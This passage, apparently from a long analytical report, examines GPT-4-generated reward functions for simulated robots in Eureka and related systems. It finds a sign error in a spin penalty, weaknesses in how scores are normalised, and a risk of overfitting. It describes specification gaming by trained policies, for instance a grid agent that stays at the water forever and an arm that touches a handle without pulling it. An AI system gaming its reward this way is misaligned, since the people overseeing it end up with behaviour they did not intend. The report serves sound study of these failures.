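In the Eureka variant where a person comments on the robot's behaviour, the first draft of the Humanoid reward looks far more careful than the other generated rewards. It already penalises energy use, joints at their limits and falling. It would be the best evidence for the claim if its function did not take the same 16 inputs, with the same names and in the same order, as the expert reward in Rofunc. These inputs include `energy_cost_scale`, `joints_at_limit_cost_scale` and `death_cost`.

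The observation code that Eureka's standard loop gives GPT-4 for this task contains none of those three names, so either the prompt for this experiment included the first lines of the expert function, or GPT-4 had memorised them. Either way, the engineers who wrote that function had thought of the penalties first, and GPT-4 only had to write formulas for quantities they had already named.

GPT-4 added penalties beyond the expert's list only later, in response to a person's feedback. The first policy moved by squat-jumping. When the person complained, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, and the next policy waddled with its torso very low. GPT-4 penalised a low torso, and the robot started hopping on one foot. GPT-4 then penalised uneven use of the legs and fast rotation. But language models leave out penalties too. In that same revision, GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty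 it had written one round earlier, and the person had to ask for it back.

These terms have also become harder to overlook, because robot-learning libraries now supply them ready-made. mujocolab's documentation lists functions that penalise motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, joints beyond their limits, electrical power and early failure. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* includes one that penalises a body for straying from its target height. An engineer still has to switch on each function and choose its weight, so a penalty can go unused. But these lists are also available as training data, so a newer model could write a longer list of penalties than GPT-4 did in 2023 by reproducing the ones engineers usually include, without being able to predict what might go wrong with a particular robot.

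### How people go wrong when they design rewards

If experts mostly remember the relevant terms, their rewards must go wrong in some other way. The two survey figures that Ma and colleagues use to motivate Eureka don't help much in finding it. They credit both to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The 92% who design rewards by trial and error are 22 of the 24 experts surveyed. The 89% figure for sub-optimal rewards doesn't appear in the paper's main text, and it presumably covers only some of the experts, since no whole number out of 24 comes to 89%. A sub-optimal reward could also have a missing term or a badly chosen weight, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

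Self-driving research looks similar. Booth and colleagues cite another 2023 paper, by Knox and colleagues, which surveyed publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found that all of them reported designing the reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also cite the survey for the same warning about shaping that Popov and colleagues gave after their brick-stacking work. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* has separate parts on misalignment from shaping, trial and error, and discounting. Each of these can misalign a reward even when it has every term it needs.

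The experiments by Booth and colleagues are more informative than their survey. They used a simple world called Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer picks four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

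In their first experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true goal. They then lowered the discount factor, a training setting, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared rankings of 107 rewards across four learning algorithms. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth had 0.25. Agents trained on one of these rewards were well fed for an average of 232,055 steps out of a million with one algorithm and 107 with another. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the designer has tuned the reward to one algorithm and it stops working with a different one.

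Eureka could overfit its generated rewards in the same way, because it selects them with one algorithm and one group of settings. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their experiments use a single simulator and a fixed learning algorithm.

In their second experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. They call the participants experts, though passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify and seven were undergraduates. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of those rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted,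 meaning that one of their earlier rewards would have done much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

One participant ranked the agent's four possible states and set the rewards to match: 1.0 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for both. The ranking is sensible, but the agent adds up rewards over time, so its best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever. It stays hungry but collects 0.3 at nearly every step. Going to the food would risk becoming thirsty on the way, at −1.0 per step.

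That is specification gaming, even though no term is missing. The reward includes both hunger and thirst, with numbers in a reasonable order. Booth and colleagues report that 83% of the participants ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. They consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

This result shows that badly chosen numbers alone are enough to ruin a reward, even in a world with a few dozen squares and two needs. It doesn't show that people never forget terms, because participants had four slots to fill and couldn't have forgotten one.

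### What GPT-4 changed in human rewards

Another Eureka experiment comes closer to separating the effect of missing terms from the effect of combining terms badly. For several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started the loop with an expert reward in place of GPT-4's first-round reward. GPT-4 then used the training statistics to revise it as usual. The revised rewards beat both the expert rewards and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried.

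The largest published jump is on Kettle, where the success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. Call the total distance from the right hand's fingers to the kettle handle d_R, the total distance from the left hand's fingers to the bucket handle d_L, and the distance from the spout to the bucket handle s. The expert reward is

r = 1 + u − d_R − d_L,

where u = 0.5 − 2s if d_R and d_L are both below 0.7, and u = 0 otherwise. GPT-4's revision is

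r = 5u′ − 3(1 − e^(−0.1·d_R)) − 2(1 − e^(−0.1·d_L)),

where u′ = 1 − 2s under the same condition. Both versions use the same 13 positions in space. GPT-4 added no variable and no penalty, only new weights and new curves.

In the expert version, once both hands are in place, moving the spout closer adds twice as much reward as reducing the finger distances by the same amount. With GPT-4's new weights, it adds more than 30 times as much.

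The expert formula can also penalize a policy for bringing both hands within range. If the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket handle at that point, u is negative, and the policy immediately earns less reward than it would by keeping one hand slightly outside. The training log is consistent with this. The left hand's total distance stayed around 0.85 for most of the run, just outside the limit of 0.7, and the success rate never rose above 0.01. These are averages over many simulated robots, so they don't prove that the policy was avoiding the threshold. GPT-4's version moves the break-even point from 0.25 to 0.5. Its explanation mentions only that u was small and success close to zero, so it may have reduced the problem by accident.

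In CatchUnderarm, the expert reward is e^(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its goal and θ is its orientation error. GPT-4 observed that the orientation term hardly changed during training, and proposed making the reward more sensitive to it while leaving the distance term alone. But its code computes e^(−12.5d − 0.1θ), which halves the weight on orientation, the opposite of what it proposed, and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. The success rate still rose from 0.33 to 0.64. This is less surprising given that F, for this task, checks only whether the object is within 0.03 of its goal and ignores orientation. The winning revision gave less weight to a consideration that the experts had included and F leaves out.

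Ma and colleagues hypothesise from these experiments that people already have the common sense but lack the engineering skill. This conflicts with the usual claim that the language model supplies the common sense. The difference matters for specification gaming because an extra precaution might protect against unforeseen exploits in a way that better weights and curves don't. Better scaling makes it easier for training to find high-scoring behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted it.

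The hypothesis is based on success rates, though. On Kettle, F measures whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A policy that strained every motor in both hands could still succeed, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a missing torque penalty. Neither the experts' Kettle reward nor GPT-4's has one, so if physical hands would need it, both left it out.

The people in these comparisons are also unusually well qualified, because they are active researchers who designed the tasks themselves. A beginner writing a reward for a walking robot could easily forget a penalty term for joint limits, and GPT-4 might supply it, particularly if the prompt asked for safe behaviour. The claim that language models add penalty terms people leave out is most plausible for beginners, but none of these experiments compares GPT-4 with them.

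## Do the added penalties do what their names say?

A penalty helps only if its formula penalises the behaviour it is named for. One of the three penalties in the nine rewards from Eureka's standard loop is wrong, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### A speed limit that spares the fastest spinning

The faulty penalty is the one on spinning that GPT-4 added to its ShadowHand reward. It is named `angular_velocity_penalty`, and GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. If w is the speed at which the object spins, the code that Ma and colleagues print computes

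penalty(w) = e^(−10(w − 5)) if w > 5, and 0 otherwise,

and subtracts the result from the reward at every step. The limit of 5 is presumably in radians per second, which is a little under one full turn per second.

The minus sign in the exponent is a problem because it makes the penalty largest just above the limit and almost zero at much higher speeds. At w = 5.01 the penalty is 0.90, which is severe because the orientation reward cannot exceed 1 and averaged 0.32 in the previous training run. The penalty falls to 0.37 at 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5, and 0.00005 at 6.

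Ma and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their code. The same shape appears in the main-text figure that illustrates the kinds of edit GPT-4 can make. That version has a limit of 0.5, a decay rate of 5 and a weight of 0.2, so it never subtracts more than 0.2, and at w = 2 it subtracts about 0.0001.

The penalty could easily be repaired by subtracting either 1 − e^(−10(w − 5)), which is zero at w = 5 and rises towards 1, or a linear term such as 0.2(w − 5). GPT-4 used the exponential form correctly for the finger distances in its Kettle reward.

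| Speed w | GPT-4's penalty | 1 − e^(−10(w − 5)) | 0.2(w − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.2 |
| 10 | about 0 | about 1 | 1 |

Both repairs penalize fast spinning more than slow spinning, as any speed penalty should, but neither is perfect. The first flattens out so quickly that slowing from 10 to 6 increases the policy's reward by almost nothing. The second, a straight line, rewards slowing down equally at every speed above the limit, but it has no upper bound and could outweigh the orientation reward.

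### Why the score did not expose the error

The fitness score F rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty. On paper that looks like a successful revision.

It's weak evidence, though. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the second reward was presumably the best of up to 16 candidates, a selection that favours lucky runs. The first policy was still improving when its training stopped, so a slightly longer run might have narrowed the gap.

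F for this task also doesn't measure the object's speed, which the penalty is supposed to limit. It counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row, and a hand that turns the object faster could reach more of them before time runs out. A penalty that enforced the speed limit might therefore have scored worse than the broken one, in which case Eureka would have discarded it.

How the policy responded to the penalty is unknown because the published statistics don't include the object's speed. A policy that starts slow and speeds up gradually would reach the penalized range first, and might keep the object below 5 to avoid it. The penalty would then work, but by accident. However, a flick of the finger can take the object from below 5 to above 6 in one step, avoiding the penalty. Testing this would require several training runs each with the penalty, without it, and with a corrected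 version, recording the object's speed in every run.

### Other terms that miss their target

The other two penalties among the nine rewards correctly lower the reward, one for large actions and the other for distant fingertips. The fingertip penalty does this even though the reward it belongs to correlates negatively with the expert reward.

The rewards that GPT-4 wrote with a person's feedback are more mixed. For example, the penalty against jumping, `feet_off_ground`, checks whether two numbers in the robot's observations are exactly zero. If the observations are in the order that Ma and colleagues print for this task, those numbers are the forces at two joints, and the foot sensors are 21 places further along. The code also adds up the count over every robot in the simulator and subtracts the same total from each robot's reward, so a robot that jumps loses no more than one that walks.

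Two revisions later, GPT-4 added a penalty "for not using both legs equally". Its formula is |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, where p₁ and p₂ are the positions of two joints on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalty is 1 when both joints are at 0, even though their positions are equal, and 0 when one joint is at 1 and the other is at 0. To measure the difference between the positions, the code would need to subtract one from the other.

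The same revision also penalizes fast rotation of the robot's body, and this penalty works as described. When the rotation speed exceeds a limit, the penalty replaces the whole reward with −1, no matter how large the excess is. So GPT-4 could write a sound speed penalty in 2023, but it didn't always do so.

### Two likely causes in Eureka's prompt

The first likely cause is the prompt's tip to keep terms in range with an exponential. This is good advice for a reward, since e^(−20 × error) equals 1 when the error is zero and falls as the error grows. GPT-4 had used that expression for the orientation term a few lines earlier. It gave the angular-velocity penalty the same form, with excess speed in place of error, so the penalty is largest when there is no excess speed and shrinks as the excess grows.

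*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) provides some indirect support. It used a slightly later version of GPT-4 and a prompt with no such tip. For a task in which two hands open a pair of scissors, GPT-4 wrote a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the scissors' linear and angular speeds, which grows with speed as it should. None of the three rewards printed in the paper contains an exponential. Three examples from a different setup can't prove that the tip was the cause.

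The second candidate is the advice in the reward reflection prompt to rescale, rewrite or discard a term that hardly changes, on the grounds that training cannot optimise it. That reason is often correct, but a penalty also hardly changes when the policy avoids the behaviour it penalises. If a robot never hits its joint limits, the joint-limit penalty will be zero throughout training and will count as a fault under this advice.

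It is an inference that this advice harms good penalties, because Ma and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 discarded a working one. Their Humanoid example comes close to showing such a case. GPT-4 discarded a term because all its values were 0, but the paper doesn't show what the term measured. One round later, GPT-4 concluded that a term for torso height had "little impact" because its values stayed around 3.27. Those values correspond to a steady torso height of about 1.2 metres, so the robot may have been staying upright. GPT-4 kept this term and rescaled it.

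The rule suggests why the loop would have trouble fixing the ShadowHand formula, but it can't explain why GPT-4 wrote the formula the wrong way round. The broken penalty stays near zero whether the object spins slowly or very fast, so the statistics look much the same in both cases. Adding the object's actual speed to the summary would distinguish them.

The wording of the prompt does seem to matter. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which terms to adjust in a reward for inserting a peg into a hole, without telling it that constant values were a bad sign. No collisions had occurred in the samples, and GPT-4 left the collision penalty alone, commenting "no change as no collision is detected". This was sensible, because a penalty for a rare accident should be inactive most of the time. A loop that treats inactive terms as defective will tend to remove the precautions that the case for prevention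 relies on.

### Does every added term create something new to exploit?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes each shaping component as a new surface for exploitation. The survey is about training language models, but its reasoning also applies to robots. A policy rewarded only for finishing the task has few ways to earn reward without finishing it. Each extra term adds a quantity the policy can raise or lower without doing the task, so the survey recommends developing the shaping and the defences against gaming together.

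The ShadowHand penalty fits this argument. Under GPT-4's first draft, a given orientation earned the same reward at any speed. With the penalty, a policy whose object spins at 5.1 can gain 0.36 per step by speeding it up to 5.5. GPT-4 added the term to discourage fast spinning, but it created an incentive to spin faster that the first draft didn't have. For the reasons above, this doesn't show that the policy ever exploited that incentive.

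But leaving terms out isn't safe either. Popov and colleagues' arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, and Krcah's jumping creatures gamed a score that consisted of a single height measurement. A correct penalty also removes some ways to game the reward, because those tricks no longer score well. The survey's argument is therefore best read as a warning that each new term carries a risk, which depends heavily on whether its formula is right.

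People can still read reward code and repair it, as Ma and colleagues argue. They contrast the cluttered expert reward for PushBlock with GPT-4's version, which they call clean, interpretable and suitable for people to inspect and edit. The angular-velocity error is in one line, and a reader can find it by trying two speeds. Nobody could do that with a reward stored in a neural network's millions of weights.

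People don't always read readable code closely. The faulty formula appears twice in a paper with nine authors, once in a prominent figure, without comment either time. Tidy names may make errors harder to notice, because a reader who sees `angular_velocity_penalty` next to a sentence explaining that it penalises large angular velocities has little reason to work out the exponential. Skimming is also more likely to reveal a missing term than a term that reads the wrong sensor. The person who caught the missing low-torso penalty never questioned `feet_off_ground`, which stayed in every later version.

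### Correcting the numbers but keeping the terms

One line of work automates part of the repair. Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, start from the view that a language model's template for a reward is generally sound but that its numbers aren't calibrated for real robots. Zeng and colleagues developed the idea into a method called self-alignment, which works as follows:

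1. GPT-4 lists what the robot should and shouldn't do, then writes a reward function with every number exposed as an adjustable parameter.
2. A policy trains on this reward for a while, and the system collects about ten of its attempts.
3. GPT-4 reads a text summary of how each attempt ended and ranks them from best to worst. The reward function ranks the same attempts by the reward they earned.
4. Where the two rankings disagree, a search looks for parameter values that bring the reward into line with GPT-4's ranking, and training continues with the new values.

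The search treats GPT-4 as a judge who is usually right. It assumes that the probability of GPT-4 preferring attempt a to attempt b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^(βR(a)) / (e^(βR(a)) + e^(βR(b))),

where R is the total reward for an attempt under the current parameters, and β, set to 0.9, controls how reliable the judge is. If the rankings agree but the policy still fails, GPT-4 suggests which parameters to raise or lower.

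This can stop some gaming. In the cabinet tasks, a high reward for reaching the handle and a low one for pulling it produced a policy that kept touching the handle without pulling it, because pulling risked losing contact. GPT-4 ranked attempts higher when they pulled the handle further, so the method increased the weight on pulling. In a task where a robot pushes a chair to a target, the final success rate was 84% with the full method, compared with 69% with fixed parameters.

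Zeng and colleagues also report large wins over Eureka, including 100% against 0% on opening a door. That comparison is not very informative because their Eureka policies trained for five epochs, or rounds of training, before each revision, while the original ShadowHand run lasted roughly 3,000 epochs.

Self-alignment cannot replace a term that measures the wrong thing. One reward printed in the self-alignment paper, for opening a drawer, has an `alignment_reward` and an `approach_reward`, both just the negative distance to the handle. The search can change the two weights, but no weight will make `alignment_reward` measure alignment. The angular-velocity penalty might be salvageable, because lowering its decay rate from 10 to nearly zero would make it an almost constant penalty for any speed above 5. But GPT-4's rankings would have to lead the search to lower the rate, and they depend only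 on the last moment of each attempt, so an object that spun wildly and then came to rest would look fine.

The judge, GPT-4, also makes mistakes. It misranked attempts whose numbers differed only slightly, and in one case ranked the gripper closest to a drawer fourth out of five. When the task was to open the drawer, it ranked a barely open drawer above one that was open seven times as far, because the gripper was better aligned. Zeng and colleagues note that people would assume further is better, but for GPT-4 they had to add "as much as possible" to the instruction.

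### Checking reward code before training

Recent systems check generated code, but many of the checks test whether it runs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that tests whether each candidate reward executes and returns output of the right shape and type, and sends failures back to the language model for repair. This avoids wasted training, but the angular-velocity penalty would pass these tests.

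*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, finds a similar gap in Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, two systems that check constraints while a robot is working. Code-as-Monitor confirms that its generated code runs, but neither system checks whether its constraints match what the task requires. The survey credits Eureka with such a check because Eureka ranks rewards by the task score after training. That credit is fair but limited, since the ShadowHand score rose with the faulty penalty in place.

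A more demanding approach checks the code against recorded examples. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write success detectors for real robots, which return 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The agents receive a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and revise the code to classify them accurately. For inserting a pin, the resulting detector combines visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and estimated force. A check like this could catch a `feet_off_ground` term that reads the wrong sensor, provided the recordings include some jumping. For safety, *ENPIRE* sets fixed limits on the robot's positions and movements rather than relying on penalty terms, and any violation ends the attempt as a failure.

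An even simpler test would have caught the ShadowHand error. It could feed the penalty increasing speeds and reject the code if the result ever went down, which takes a fraction of a second and needs no simulator. The correct direction has to be specified, but GPT-4 had already done that in its description of the term.

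## How do generated rewards score against expert rewards?

In published comparisons, generated rewards usually match or beat expert rewards on the fitness function F if the system can try enough candidates. A higher score on F is weaker evidence about specification gaming than it may seem.

### How Eureka's comparison works

Ma and colleagues compared generated and expert rewards on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks, including Humanoid and ShadowHand, come with Isaac Gym. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, in which a pair of robot hands performs tasks such as opening doors, throwing objects from palm to palm and pulling the cap off a pen.

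For each task, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the final Eureka reward and five on the expert reward, with the same learning algorithm and settings. They scored each policy at 10 points during training, kept its best score, and averaged the five best scores for each reward. They also trained policies on F, a baseline they call Sparse. On the Dexterity tasks F is nearly always 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average is a success rate.

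The Isaac tasks measure F in different units, such as the time a pole stays upright or the distance a robot covers. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues use a human-normalised score:

score = (F_method − F_sparse) / |F_expert − F_sparse|

A reward that does as well as training on F directly (Sparse) scores 0, and one that matches the expert reward normally scores 1. A score of 2 means twice the expert reward's improvement over Sparse.

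### What the 83% and the 52% count

According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the results section, Eureka's rewards match or exceed the expert rewards on all 9 Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, and do worse on the other five. That makes 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's figure includes ties.

A tie can mean that both rewards solved the task or that neither did. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, reran Eureka on the same tasks with a newer language model and got both kinds of tie. Balancing a pole on a cart is so easy that the generated and expert rewards do equally well. In TwoCatchUnderarm, where each hand throws an object to the other, every reward they list scores 0.

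The abstract's other figure is an average improvement of 52%. A few scores were extremely high, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range 0 to 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks. Some limit was necessary, because a score like the 17 that Yang and colleagues report for the cabinet task, FrankaCabinet, would dominate the average. But these limits let a task count for a gain of up to 200% and a loss of only up to 100%.

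The formula also produces large scores whenever the expert reward barely works. In the expert success rates that Yang and colleagues reprint from the Eureka paper, 8 of the 20 Dexterity tasks are at 6% or lower. The rate on Kettle is 2%, so a generated reward that succeeds 6% of the time reaches the ceiling of 3. Each task at the ceiling adds about 7 percentage points to the overall average, so five tasks like Kettle would account for about 34 of the 52 points.

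The formula breaks down on a few tasks. In Scissors, training on F alone succeeds 99% of the time and training with the expert reward succeeds 96% of the time, so the expert reward scores −1 instead of 1. In SwingCup, both success rates round to zero, so the formula divides by zero or a number close to it. Ma and colleagues' note on the clipping doesn't cover these cases.

The gains are still real. Yang and colleagues' rerun of Eureka reached 89% on Kettle, which is far above 2% on any scale. But the 52% partly reflects how weak some of the expert rewards were.

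### Which parts of Eureka the scores depend on

Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka with parts removed or replaced. When they cut the reward reflection down to the values of F alone, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for more complex robots. Eureka also did worse on both benchmarks without evolution, when GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards in one round instead of 16 followed by 16 revisions. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but the rewards still matched or exceeded expert level on most Isaac tasks.

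The case for prevention relies on the knowledge a language model has before any training. But Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's first-round rewards were below expert level on average and overtook the expert rewards only during revision. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, still did well with the same search. Much of Eureka's advantage therefore seems to come from trying rewards out and measuring F.

Supplying the right terms wasn't enough either. Ma and colleagues adapted the template system from Language to Rewards, building its ready-made functions from terms in the expert rewards where they could. The adapted system kept up on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on complex ones. The Humanoid reward printed in the paper has terms for torso height, speed and direction, but its normalised score is 0.

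### Text2Reward's results without a search

Xie and colleagues compared rewards generated by Text2Reward with expert rewards on 17 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld benchmarks. They trained five policies per reward and measured the final success rate and how quickly training reached it. The generated rewards did about as well as the expert rewards or better on 13 of the 17 tasks. On four of those 13, they did better on at least one measure, such as success rate for picking up a cube or training speed for opening a cabinet door.

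Text2Reward is a cleaner test of what GPT-4 can write, because it doesn't search through hundreds of candidates with F. Without that search, GPT-4's rewards were roughly level with the experts'. Eureka's were 52% better, and that gap can't be attributed entirely to the search because the benchmarks differ, but it fits the pattern in Eureka's own tests.

Stacking one cube on another was among the harder tasks, and robots trained on GPT-4's first rewards could not do it reliably. A person then watched videos of the robot and gave GPT-4 two rounds of comments. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% for rewards that GPT-4 had first written with a worked example, and improved less for those it had written without one.

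Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 94% to 100% for simulated legged robots on six movements, such as a backflip. They had no expert rewards to compare with, and they judged success themselves from videos.

### Is the comparison fair?

Eureka's most obvious advantage is its search, which picks the best of up to 400 rewards per task, while the expert reward is a single fixed function. The experts presumably also used trial and error, but nobody knows how many versions they tried. Retraining the winning reward five times removes most of the benefit of a lucky training run. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated, and Ma and colleagues' confidence intervals cover only the final training runs.

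Expert rewards can also include goals that F doesn't measure, as the Humanoid reward does with its penalties for effort and joint strain. A reward that trades some speed for gentler movement will score lower on F even if it does exactly what its designers wanted. The same precautions that might prevent gaming can therefore lower an expert reward's score.

Keeping the best of 10 checkpoints may also help Eureka slightly. Ma and colleagues apply this rule to every method, but they note that training is less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the expert rewards. Taking the best checkpoint raises the score more when a run is uneven.

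Other conditions favour the expert rewards. Xie and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, kept training settings that had been tuned for the expert rewards. This could seriously disadvantage the generated rewards, since Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards shifted a lot when they changed a single setting.

Some of Eureka's task descriptions were also wrong. The one for DoorCloseInward describes a closed door that has to be opened, although the task is to close it, whereas the experts knew what their own tasks were. The search can correct this mistake, since a reward that trains the robot to open the door will score worse on F than one that trains it to close the door. But F is then supplying information about the goal that the description got wrong, so the final score can't be credited entirely to GPT-4's understanding.

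GPT-4's training data might also have included the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues think this unlikely because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when that data ends. Their argument is weaker for the older MuJoCo version of Humanoid, where Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official one. Memorising the official reward wouldn't explain how Eureka beat it, but it could have given GPT-4 a good starting point.

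### Newer systems and larger budgets

Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, divides the work between a language model and a numerical optimiser. The model is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and the loop works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes 16 candidate rewards. The system discards near-duplicates and gives each term an uncertainty score, which is higher when fewer of the candidates contain it.
2. For each remaining reward, a method called Bayesian optimisation adjusts the numbers. It builds a statistical estimate of how the task score depends on them, trains a policy with the most promising values, and updates the estimate. Rewards with unusual terms get more attempts.
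3. DeepSeek-V3 reads the results and revises the terms, and the cycle repeats.

Yang and colleagues say URDP outperforms expert rewards on 89% of 35 tasks. Counting from their table gives 28 wins, 4 ties and 3 losses, a win rate of 80%, or 91% if ties count as wins. On Dexterity, URDP's average success rate is 0.675, compared with 0.459 for the expert rewards.

On the Isaac tasks, URDP's average normalised score is 3.42 and Eureka's is 1.61, but most of the difference comes from FrankaCabinet. If each task's score is capped at 3, as Ma and colleagues do, the averages are about 1.80 and 1.40.

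In the same paper, Yang and colleagues also reran Eureka. When they gave it about as many training runs per task as URDP needed, its rewards did worse than the expert rewards on 12 of the 29 original tasks. When they let it continue until it stopped improving, usually after 60 to 110 runs, its rewards did worse on only three. The table shows their success rates for six Dexterity tasks, with the number of training runs in brackets.

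| Task | Expert reward | Eureka, fewer runs | Eureka, more runs | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockStack | 0.69 | 0.12 (53) | 0.67 (112) | 0.68 |
| BottleCap | 0.91 | 0.25 (67) | 0.88 (96) | 0.89 |
| GraspAndPlace | 0.87 | 0.43 (59) | 0.75 (85) | 0.77 |
| Scissors | 0.96 | 0.69 (44) | 1.00 (77) | 1.00 |
| CatchAbreast | 0.37 | 0.34 (54) | 0.66 (83) | 0.67 |
| SwingCup | 0.00 | 0.53 (51) | 0.84 (87) | 0.84 |

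Both Eureka columns use the same language model and tasks, so the extra search explains why most of the losses become wins. Even the longer search fell short of the experts on three tasks, shown in the first three rows. On BottleCap, training on F with no shaping also reaches 0.91.

These figures need some caution. Yang and colleagues copied the Isaac and Dexterity expert scores from the Eureka paper without rerunning those rewards. In their summary, they also misreport the average expert score for ManiSkill2 as 0.434, just below Eureka's 0.449. The six expert scores in their detailed table average 0.496, which is higher than Eureka's average.

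Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the search in a different way in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*. Their system keeps a table of how often each variable has appeared in a reward and how much success followed, so that GPT-4 can use results from older rounds, which Eureka's revision prompt leaves out. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables that have done well but appeared rarely. A separate GPT-4 conversation reads the code for F and rewrites the task description to match it, which should catch errors like the one about the door.

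On the 20 Dexterity tasks, the new system did better than Eureka on 9, equally well on 5 and worse on 6. Heng and colleagues don't include expert rewards among their baselines, but they report another Eureka score for CatchAbreast, 0.50, which falls between Yang and colleagues' 0.34 and 0.66. The expert score is 0.37, so whether Eureka beats it depends on who ran Eureka and for how long.

Neither paper tests a current model. Heng and colleagues still used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V3 is nearly two years old. A newer model might write much better first drafts, which would make the search matter less.

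### When revision makes a reward worse

When Yang and colleagues reran Eureka, performance got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward and kept the same terms.

In the Humanoid example, DeepSeek-V3's first reward added the robot's forward speed to a "consistency" bonus of up to 1, which was highest when the robot moved at the average speed of all the simulated robots. Its normalised score was 2.27, more than double the expert's. The next two revisions cut the weight on speed from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, and the score fell to 0.41 and then 0.03.

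With a weight of 0.1, running at 5 metres per second adds only 0.5 to the reward, while robots that all stand still collect the full bonus of 1. Running steadily would still earn more in total, but the smaller speed reward does much less to steer training towards it. The paper doesn't show what the robots did. The change may come from Eureka's advice to rescale any term that is much larger than the others, since a speed term becomes large when the robot runs well. Eureka keeps the best reward from any round, so the bad change wastes training runs but doesn't lower the final result.

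Small differences between scores may be mostly luck. In one URDP run on ShadowHand, Bayesian optimisation raised a reward's score from 0.93 to 1.17, moving it from below the expert reward to above it. The printed code contains two adjusted numbers, but one has no effect because the formula never uses it. The other changes the reward by at most 0.04 per step, in a function that gives a bonus of 100 for reaching the target. Such a small change is unlikely to have made the policy 25% better. The optimiser tries several values and keeps the best result, so it will often pick a lucky run.

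### What a higher F shows about gaming

A higher F is evidence against one kind of gaming, in which a policy collects shaping rewards without completing the task. Popov and colleagues' arm collected its grasping reward without stacking the brick, so an F that measured finished stacks would have been 0. When a generated reward raises the success rate from 2% to 89%, the policy must be doing more than collecting shaping rewards.

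Eureka and URDP both select rewards for raising the task score F, so a high F could still come from a trick, such as exploiting a simulator fault.

On ShadowHand, F scores don't help a designer who cares how fast the object spins to choose between rewards. One of URDP's printed rewards for this task gives the hand more reward for spinning the object faster, and its normalised score is 1.88. In a separate experiment on the same task, Yang and colleagues removed a term named `angvel_penalty` from another reward, and the score went down. So a term that encourages fast spinning and a term whose name suggests it discourages fast spinning can both appear in rewards that do well on F.

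Ma and colleagues once compared policies by human preference instead of F, but they left out the expert reward. They showed 20 students videos of two Humanoid policies, one trained on the best reward from the standard loop and one on a reward revised using a person's comments. A large majority preferred the second, even though it ran a little slower.

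## What does it mean when generated and expert rewards correlate negatively?

A score on F doesn't show whether a generated reward encourages the same behaviour as the expert reward, so Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between the two. For a few high-scoring Eureka rewards it was negative, meaning that the generated reward tended to go down when the expert reward went up. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 had discovered something people had missed. But a policy that games F by doing what the experts tried to discourage could also produce a negative correlation. The correlation can even be negative when exactly the same behaviour maximises both rewards.

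### How Eureka measures reward correlation

Ma and colleagues wanted to check that Eureka wasn't just rewriting expert rewards in different code. GPT-4 could have done this because reinforcement learning researchers have used many of the Isaac tasks for years.

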